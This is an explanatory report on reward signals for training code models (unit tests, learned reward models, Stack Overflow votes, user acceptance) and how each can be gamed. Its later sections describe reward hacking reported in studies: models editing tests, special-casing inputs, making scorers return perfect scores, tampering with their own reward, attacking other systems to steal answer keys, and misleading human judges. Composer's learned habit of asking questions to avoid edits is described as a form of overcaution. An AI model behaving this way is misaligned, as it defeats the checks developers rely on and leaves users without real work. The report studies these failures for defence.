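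The researchers generated 100 programs for each question, ran them on 100 tests, and picked the program that passed the most. On HumanEval Plus, this raised Llama3-8B from 53.6% to 72.0% and GPT-4o-mini from 83.0% to 86.4%. Llama3-8B gained much less on LiveCodeBench, rising from 12.0% to 15.2%. Within HumanEval Plus, adding tests helped most on the harder problems, but giving those problems a larger share of a fixed test budget added about half a point at best.

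Ma and colleagues also measured how often the tests were wrong about programs from Llama3.1-8B.

| Tests from CodeRM-8B | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.17% | 38.55% |
| 100 combined | 16.48% | 22.71% |

Combining 100 tests greatly reduced the number of correct programs rejected, but it let more wrong ones pass. This is probably because a single test can reject a correct program if the test's expected value is wrong. In a vote, the other tests can override that error, but they can also override the few tests that catch a rare bug.

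This trade-off matters more for training than for choosing an answer. Suppose only 200 of a policy's 1,000 programs are correct and the combined error rates apply. The tests would accept about 155 correct programs and 132 wrong ones, so 46% of the rewarded programs would be wrong. With a single test, the share would be 42%. On a hard task, more tests would let the policy learn from more of its correct programs without making a reward more trustworthy. Ma and colleagues used their tests only to choose answers, so their work doesn't show how a policy would respond to them in training.

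Another risk is that the test writer could treat a bug's output as the expected result, because it is given a candidate program as well as the question.

Running so many tests is also slow. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge a new unit test without running it. The model predicts whether the test will work, whether it will reach lines of code that the existing tests miss, and whether it will catch more of the artificial bugs that researchers insert to measure how good a set of tests is. On validation data, its average F1 score was 0.69, where 1 would mean no mistakes.

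That may be enough for a first filter, but the totals look more accurate than the individual predictions. Bruches and colleagues found that 36% of the tests written by GPT-5 were useful, and their model predicted 33%. But it predicted 41% in Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% in Java, where the true figure was 7%. The overall prediction was close because the errors mostly cancelled out. The model scores tests rather than programs, and the researchers did not try it in reinforcement learning. They also excluded projects that needed extra installation steps, so their results do not show that dependencies are no longer a problem.

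### Predicting the test result

A developer with incomplete tests can also train a reward model on the test results and use its scores as the reward. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, even though all their code prompts came with tests. Some prompts had only a few tests, so they considered a pass to be a noisy sign of correctness. On in-house sets of LeetCode problems, the reward model clearly worked better as a reward than the raw test results, and they used it in all their later experiments.

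A reward model trained on noisy test results can be more accurate than the results themselves. Suppose one problem's tests are too weak to catch a program that uses a set and loses the order of a list. If the tests for many other problems catch this mistake, the reward model can learn to give such programs a low score, including the one that passed. This works only when the gaps in the tests differ from problem to problem. If no test in the collection checks the order, the results can't teach the reward model to penalise losing it.

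DeepSeek's and AceCoder's results conflict, and a likely reason is that some reward models are much better than others. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more careful attempt, starting with DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 problems with verified tests. Each problem has at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these problems with an ordinary test reward. They saved the programs it wrote during training and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 preference pairs. They also added pairs in which the rejected program answered a different problem, so that the model would learn to penalise good-looking but irrelevant code.

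A learned score has no natural lowest value, and the model may give broken code a high score if it looks plausible. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues therefore accept only answers with a single block of code that parses. The final reward is

reward = ln(1 + e^score) if the code is valid, and 0 otherwise

For valid code, the converted score is always above zero. A score of −2 becomes about 0.13, while a score of 5 barely changes. A bad program that parses therefore always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't.

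They then trained new policies with GRPO, using either this reward or the usual pass-or-fail test reward. The other two problem sets in the table, KodCode and rStarCoder, have machine-written tests. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Training problems | Model | Before | Test reward | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 24.96% | 37.01% | 38.56% |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.79% | 39.12% | 43.35% |
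| KodCode | 8B | 24.96% | 33.54% | 35.26% |
| KodCode | 14B | 31.79% | 37.73% | 39.44% |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 24.96% | 35.43% | 36.07% |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.79% | 38.42% | 40.60% |

CodeScaler beat the test reward in all six comparisons. Its largest lead, 4.23 points, was on DeepCoder, but it had already learned from test results on those problems. Its leads of 0.64 to 2.18 points on the other two sets are probably a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar problems.

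Zhu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to the finer detail in the scores. When every program in a group fails its tests, CodeScaler can still give the most promising attempt the highest score. But it also scores some programs above others when all of them are correct, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies differences that may have nothing to do with correctness. For a similar reason, Cursor leaves out the division when training Composer.

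### Where CodeScaler's knowledge comes from

Training with CodeScaler's scores as the reward, without any test cases, raised the 8B model's average from 24.96% to 39.60%, a gain of 14.64 points. The training set combined 24,000 problems from DeepCoder with 20,000 model-written problems that had no tests. Training on the DeepCoder problems alone had already raised the average to 38.56%, so the problems without tests added about one point.

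The earlier stages also depended on tests. The developers needed verified problems to label the preference pairs, and a full training run with a test reward to produce the programs. CodeScaler extends a reward signal derived from tests, rather than from human preference, to new problems.

Human preferences may still contribute a little, because CodeScaler started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model trained on preferences. By itself, that model was a poor reward. An 8B policy trained with it on DeepCoder averaged 29.33%, nearly eight points below one trained with the test reward. On the larger set of 44,000 problems, training collapsed as the policy's answers became extremely long.

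The researchers also separated the effect of the safeguards from that of the test labels. With the original Skywork model as the reward, the policy scored 18.50% on LiveCodeBench. Adding the checks for valid code raised this to 20.74%, and switching to the version trained on test results raised it to 24.80%.

Better tests also produced a better reward model. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues took the labels from KodCode's machine-written tests instead of DeepCoder's verified ones, the resulting policy's score on Codeforces problems fell from 15.95% to 11.58%. Treating programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as correct lowered the average in the main DeepCoder experiment from 38.56% to 37.94%. The drop is small, but it suggests that AceCoder's looser rule for choosing preferred programs may have slightly hurt its results.

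CodeScaler is most clearly useful where developers could write tests but don't want to spend the time to run them. In one comparison on 467 contest problems, a system that wrote and ran eight tests per problem took 3.20 seconds to choose among eight programs. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds and chose about equally well.

There is much less evidence about cases without tests. Paul and colleagues point out that most models built to replace code execution handle self-contained Python, where running the code already works well. CodeScaler also chose better programs in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, but it beat the general-purpose Skywork model by at most 1.9 points in any of these languages. The tasks were still short and self-contained, and the researchers could measure success only because they had tests.

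### Where votes fit

Community votes can be used to reward some answers that tests can't check. Stack Overflow users vote on explanations as well as code, so a reward model trained on their votes can score an answer that contains no program. For a general question about a long-established library, that score could be a reasonable reward.

Community votes apply to whole answers, code and explanation together, and most of those answers are old. People wrote them, and a policy may make mistakes that people rarely make, such as recommending a function that doesn't exist. A reward model trained on few examples of such mistakes may not penalise them.

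Developers who have tests can avoid this mismatch by using them to label the policy's own programs. In *PLUM*, a model's own mistakes worked best as rejected answers, and CodeScaler's training pairs came from a policy partway through training. A reward model trained on votes has no labels for the policy's programs, so it always has to extrapolate to them.

The questions differ too. A question on a public forum has to make sense to strangers, while someone using a coding agent may ask about a private project with thousands of files. The best plan for reorganising that project depends on code that no Stack Overflow voter has seen.

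There is little direct evidence that votes help with questions that can't be tested. In the *WorldPM* experiment, training on votes raised the resulting policy's score on open questions by only about one point, and a language model did the grading.

### Learning from what developers accept and keep

Coding tools offer a fresher source of human choices because their users respond to the model's own output. A programmer may accept a suggestion, dismiss it, or accept it and later undo it. Unlike community and arena voters, the programmer usually sees only one suggestion and must decide whether it is good enough for the task.

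*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor used users' responses to train first Tab, its autocomplete model, and then Composer. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, and converts the users' responses into rewards. After updating the model, it runs benchmarks to catch obvious regressions, then releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

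The speed keeps the training data close to the policy's current behaviour. If the data came from a much older version, the developers might keep correcting a habit the model had already lost, or push a useful change too far.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
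| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These changes are modest, but they come from people doing real work, which no benchmark can fully imitate. They are also hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or say how uncertain the changes are. If the rewards used the same signals as the first two rows, the results show that training achieved its immediate aim, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

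Whether a user keeps an edit is probably a better signal than whether they first accepted it, because someone may accept a suggestion after a quick glance and delete it when it breaks something. But an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for years, and a programmer can delete a good edit because they changed their mind about the feature. An edit's survival also may not show how thoroughly the user tested it.

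The rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to make progress. One likely reason is that a user normally gets only one answer to a request. Without a group of answers to compare, which GRPO has, it is harder to tell a bad answer from a reasonable attempt at an impossible request.

Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. At one point, though, Composer learned to ask them to avoid making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Nothing in the reward reversed this tendency, so the number of edits kept falling until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

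GitHub also uses acceptance as a measure of success for Copilot, its tool that suggests code as people type. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. The second figure is useful because a model could raise its acceptance rate by offering shorter, safer suggestions. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning to improve Copilot's predictions of a programmer's next edit, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that acceptance was the training reward.

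For now, even Cursor uses user responses to supplement other training. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, where its developers reward correct and concise code. They add separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. These rules let the company reward things that users care about and tests miss, but somebody has to think of each rule. The developers added some only after seeing a problem, such as the model filling code comments with long reasoning.

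User responses may become more informative as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues usually receive feedback within an hour of an edit. They expect it to arrive less often when an agent works alone for several hours, but the user will then be judging finished work.

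## How can each signal be gamed?

Cursor's developers could see that Composer was gaming its reward because the number of edits fell, but gaming is often harder to spot. Tests can mislead training even when the policy attempts every task as intended, because weak tests accept some wrong programs and over-narrow tests reject some correct ones. A policy can also learn to pass the tests without doing the task, and votes have other weaknesses.

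### Tests that accept wrong programs

Suppose every correct program passes its tests, and so do 10% of the wrong ones. If a share p of the policy's programs is correct, the correct share of the rewarded programs is

p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

The last column of the table shows how few wrong programs can pass if 90% of the rewards are to go to correct ones.

| Correct programs | Programs that pass | Correct share of passing programs | Highest acceptable false-pass rate |
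|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 81% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 34% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 9% | 0.1% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by ten in all three rows, but those odds start out very low on hard problems. A pass on weak tests is therefore least reliable on the problems where the policy has the most to learn.

More training doesn't remove the error. A pass-or-fail reward treats a wrong program that passes exactly like a correct one, so in the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues derived, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. On the 5% problem, the pass rate could climb from 14.5% to nearly 100%, while the share of correct programs rose from 5% and levelled off at about 34%. In practice, a policy learns from many problems at once, and it may come to favour whichever kind of passing program is easier to write.

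Real tests can be weaker than this. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. The researchers had a model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches (code changes), and the researchers added tests to catch the ones that still passed. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

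Those figures allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, for a total of 15,000 attempts, and 3,959 of these didn't pass the original tests. If all 3,959 were wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 36%. Strong agents probably make subtler mistakes than weak ones, so the rate might be lower for a policy early in training.

The estimate also depends on the new tests being right. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their tests required details of the original fix. They corrected those tests, but even excluding these tasks left 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the passing patches. They also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the larger count still depends on the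 revised tests and their assumptions about correct behaviour.

Deciding whether a passing patch is wrong can take a lot of judgment, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. A task asks for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skip this step and still pass, because the original test only tries a password that is already text. These patches have a real bug, since they would fail for someone who had entered a number as the password. But the task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so another reviewer might call a new test that uses one too narrow.

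Patches can also break behaviour that the task description doesn't cover. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty extra changes accounted for 36.4% of the patches that were certainly incorrect. Running only the test files that the original fix modified also inflated scores noticeably. Running the project's other tests is an easy partial defence, although some of them check only coding conventions.

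The main defence is to add tests, particularly for hard tasks. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have enough tests. Strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on the easier SWE-Bench Verified.

Better tests don't always produce a better policy. Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating*, found that 2,012 of the 5,000 training problems in APPS, the benchmark used for *CodeRL*, had only one test. They added more with symbolic execution, which analyses a program to find an input for each path through it. Retraining a *CodeRL* critic, which predicts test outcomes, on the new results raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 42.5%. The policy trained with it solved 4.37% of test problems within five tries, against 4.23% for the original, a difference of three or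 four problems out of 2,500. The models were small and old, and the reward came from the critic's predictions, so this is weak evidence about what adding tests would do today when the reward comes directly from test results.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Repository tests usually come from the change that originally fixed the bug. The programmer wrote them to check that particular fix, and they didn't need to accept every other solution.

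OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked features missing from the description in 18.8%. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

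One task is to make Pylint's diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description. A patch that does everything described fails before any test runs, unless it happens to include a function with that name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 27.4%, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 66% to 73%, but the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks. A few of the broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little.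 Others require a model to match details it was never given.

A model can pass an overly narrow test by guessing well or by remembering the original fix. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned which version of Django had introduced it. Using such a test as a reward would reinforce that kind of recall.

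Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find tasks with over-narrow tests, which reject some reasonable correct fixes. Each model was given the task and its tests, but not the original fix. The method flagged a task only if both models classified its tests as over-narrow. On tasks whose status was already known, it flagged 89% of the over-narrow ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

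An overly narrow test does more harm when the policy sometimes passes it by luck than when it never passes. One flagged task is to fix a Django date field that crashes when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly `"0-0-0"`, but the bug report doesn't specify what to return. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes eight correct fixes and one happens to return that string. That fix gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the other seven gets about −0.4, so training makes seven correct answers less likely. If none of the eight returns the string, every advantage is zero and the task only wastes computation.

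The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for these tasks and rechecked 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. However, when they forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches also passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong.

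Counting all of them as correct would raise agents' scores by up to 12 points, while the strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by about 15. Rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones are errors that partly cancel in a benchmark average, but not in training, where each task produces its own reward. Developers can repair a narrow test by loosening it or adding the missing requirement to the task description. Either way, they should check the result against wrong programs and several different correct ones.

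### When a policy learns to pass without solving the task

It is often hard to tell whether a passing program is a real solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests of existing tasks contradict the task descriptions. They either changed a single expected value or kept the correct check and added a conflicting one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so a pass nearly always meant that the model had broken its instructions.

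GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with conflicting checks. On short, self-contained problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognised particular test inputs, or interfered with the comparison between actual and expected results. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

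Passing a test with a single altered value could have an innocent explanation, because a model might take the test as a correction to the description. Passing two conflicting checks is harder to excuse, since no ordinary program could satisfy both. These models are now more than a year old, but a newer one has also gamed its graders. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model made a scoring system always return perfect scores. In two others, it used an unfair method, such as privileged access to the correct answers, after considering whether this was ethical. These are individual cases from tests of dangerous capabilities, so they don't show how often the model games ordinary coding tasks.

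Zhong and colleagues also tried several defences:

| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Almost no passes on impossible tasks, but lower scores on ordinary ones |
| Make the tests read-only | Stops edits to the tests but not the other methods |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems with conflicting checks |
| Let the model stop and ask for help | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% on repository tasks; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

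Hiding tests lowers ordinary performance because models use test failures to find their mistakes. *RLEF* avoided this by showing the model some tests and keeping others for the reward. The last row suggests that some gaming happens because a model has no acceptable way to report a broken task, which a developer can fix without changing the tests.

Developers usually build repository tasks from old bug reports and the fixes that followed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that recover the original fix from their environment instead of working it out. Hiding the tests doesn't prevent this, so developers also have to keep the fix out of the agent's reach.

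*ImpossibleBench* tested finished models, so it can't establish that test rewards taught them to game tests. Attempts to produce the behaviour through training have had mixed results. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning failed to elicit it in experiments mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. A small model may never happen to try a trick during training, in which case reinforcement learning has no chance to reward it.

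*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses two evaluators to detect gaming during training. A lenient evaluator, which the policy can exploit, provides the reward, and a strict one is used only to audit the results. If the lenient pass rate rises while the strict one doesn't, the policy is probably learning to exploit the difference. The strict evaluator has to stay out of the reward, or the policy would learn to satisfy it too.

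### Effects beyond the training tasks

Anthropic has reported the most detail about gaming in a commercial training run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Developers returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments that had caused these behaviors.

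In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. The problems included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, so the share that a policy could game was smaller. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

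In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that they knew could be gamed, to find out how such environments affect a model. The trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward, and in simulated security tests it attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

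This result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers chose every environment for its flaws. The model also seemed well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader or a way to earn a high score by misbehaving. That limits the damage in some settings, but it also means a developer could run many standard safety evaluations without noticing anything wrong.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found a related change in a run that nobody had designed to go wrong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took several versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority, such as the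 user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set implied the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

A gap near zero would mean that the model didn't side with the grader over the other authority. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. A late version's honesty also depended much more than an early version's did on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

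As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to game its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Still, a model's behavior can depend on its grader without the model gaming any tests, and a model can learn one narrow trick without learning in general what graders reward.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

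A policy can game a reward model just by finding answers that score too high, without tampering with anything. Choosing the highest-scoring answers makes this likely, since some of them rank that high only because the reward model overestimated them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one. For best-of-N selection, the true score followed the curve

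true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength used earlier). The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 gives the same true score as choosing from six. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a different formula. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem, but a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The experiment used general instructions and an artificial judge, so the numbers don't apply to code.

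A policy learns to exaggerate features that raise its score. Length is the best-documented example, and *WorldPM*'s models showed some bias towards it. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained policies on three sources of preferences, including Stack Exchange votes. Much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, and rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training.

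A policy could also game the reward through code comments. Visitors to the imitation Stack Overflow pages preferred commented code, and a reward model trained on such preferences might favour any comment at all. Figl and colleagues cite a study of open-source Java projects in which the most common faults in inline comments were describing the code wrongly and restating the obvious. A policy could add many comments of both kinds without changing its test results.

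Formatting and tone have affected other kinds of human judgment. In April 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place with long, chatty answers. The version that Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that paid annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone.

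A model trained for human approval can get better at writing wrong code that passes a short check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model with a reward meant to imitate human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge its programs. After training, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points, and the programs were harder to read.

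Developers can respond by collecting new preferences on the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model before the policy drifts much further. Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps its user data fresh in a similar way. Stack Overflow votes can't be used for this because the site's users aren't voting on the policy's answers. A developer who relies on those votes has to limit how far training goes or get newer labels elsewhere.

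### Fake votes

People can also corrupt the votes before any training begins. Upvotes earn reputation points, so some Stack Overflow users upvote their own answers from extra accounts or trade votes with friends. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues studied 1,697 posts about such fraud in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) and identified four kinds, including rings of users who repeatedly upvote one another. They also built programs to detect suspicious accounts. Stack Overflow had reduced the reputation of roughly 60% to 80% of the users these programs flagged, which suggests that its own checks catch much of the fraud.

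A few fake votes can reverse a training label. Suppose two answers have three votes and one vote, and the person who wrote the second adds three fake ones. Under *WorldPM*'s rule, the second answer wins by four votes to three. Under the logarithmic score that Askell and colleagues used, the answers would tie and the pair would be dropped, but two more fake votes would reverse the label there too. Answers with hundreds of votes are much safer under the logarithmic score.

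Stack Overflow removes fraudulent votes when it finds them, so a later copy of the data should be cleaner than an early one. A developer can also require a larger margin when both answers have few votes. None of the studies described here measured how many preference pairs fraud reverses. I expect the number to be small across millions of old questions, but fraud could matter more for recent ones, which attract fewer honest votes.

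### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. For mathematics and coding tasks, DeepSeek rewarded final answers with fixed rules and ran programs against tests. It said it avoided a neural reward model for these tasks because the policy might learn to game it during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward model would take more computation and complicate the process. Seven months earlier, in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, the company had preferred a reward model to raw test results.

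DeepSeek-R1's developers used learned rewards for general helpfulness. In the final training stage, they limited these preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking, according to the version of their paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The paper also describes a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

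Later work has narrowed the objection but not removed it. The reward model in *CodeScaler* beat rewards computed directly from tests, but it was trained on verified test results, and the general preference model it started from did much worse. DeepSeek itself kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. For general tasks, it used a language model to grade answers against criteria written for each prompt.

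### Finding and repairing the fault

A flawed test is usually easier to repair than a flawed reward model. In the Pylint task, anyone who reads the test can see the import that causes the problem. A developer can rewrite that test or add the function's name to the description without changing any other task. Aggarwal and Hu describe a project that collected 119 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow.

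Developers can't correct a flaw in a reward model by editing a line of code. If the model favours long answers, the preference may come from thousands of training pairs and affect scores on every topic. Developers have to notice the problem, guess its cause, collect new comparisons and retrain, and the new model may make different mistakes. Written grading criteria are easier to inspect, but the model that applies them can still misjudge an answer.

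Inspecting tests is slow and doesn't reveal every trick a policy might find, so developers also need to inspect the attempts. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors to look for gaming in transcripts from *ImpossibleBench*. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In one case they missed, an agent wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

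## Once code passes its tests, what do human preferences add?

When every program in a group passes its tests, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, but a programmer might still clearly prefer one, such as the neat one-liner over the clumsy loop in the list example.

Preferences between working programs are useful as a reward only if people agree on them reasonably often, and if they depend on the code and not just on how the answer presents it. People may also reject a passing program because they found a bug that the tests missed. This is valuable, but it is a judgment about functional correctness, and a better test could catch the same bug. Most available studies mix judgments about correctness, presentation and other qualities of the code, and few compare only programs that work.

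### Patches that maintainers would not merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three open-source Python projects, to review 296 patches that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It reported the results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a patch that someone proposes to a project. Maintainers decide whether to merge it into main, which makes it part of the official code. In the study, they either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

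METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

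The five models made 475 attempts at 95 tasks, and 265 attempts (56%) passed the tests. Before adjustment, the merge rate averaged 34.9 points below the pass rate, so maintainers would have merged about 21% of the attempts. That is a little over a third of the passing patches, compared with two thirds of the human ones.

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last is a preference among working programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests now passed them, but with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code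 quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

A reward for style could therefore close only part of the 24-point gap. On the same benchmark, the strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests, so better tests would probably catch some of the patches that maintainers rejected.

The comparison also isn't quite fair to either side. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after review. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

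I am more confident that the gap exists than that it is growing. It appeared in all three projects, and even when METR counted any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. Merge rates also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

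METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR staff judged whether each patch was ready to merge without substantial extra work. The agents often got the core function right but left problems with test coverage, formatting or general code quality. A script can check formatting and, to some extent, test coverage, so finding some of these problems doesn't require human preferences either. The study covered one model, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

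### Votes cast after running the code

Unlike maintainers, who are experts on one project, arena voters can be anyone. On most sites they see only the text of two answers and have to work out what the code would do. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that runs both programs. Visitors can click through the resulting web page, play the game or edit the code before they vote. The site shows the two results only when both are ready, so a faster model gets no advantage.

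Over five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code had run. To check these votes, they gave 470 of the conversations to two programmers with more than five years' experience, who had to run and try out every program. One expert agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the visitors' votes matched an expert's judgment about as often as another expert's did.

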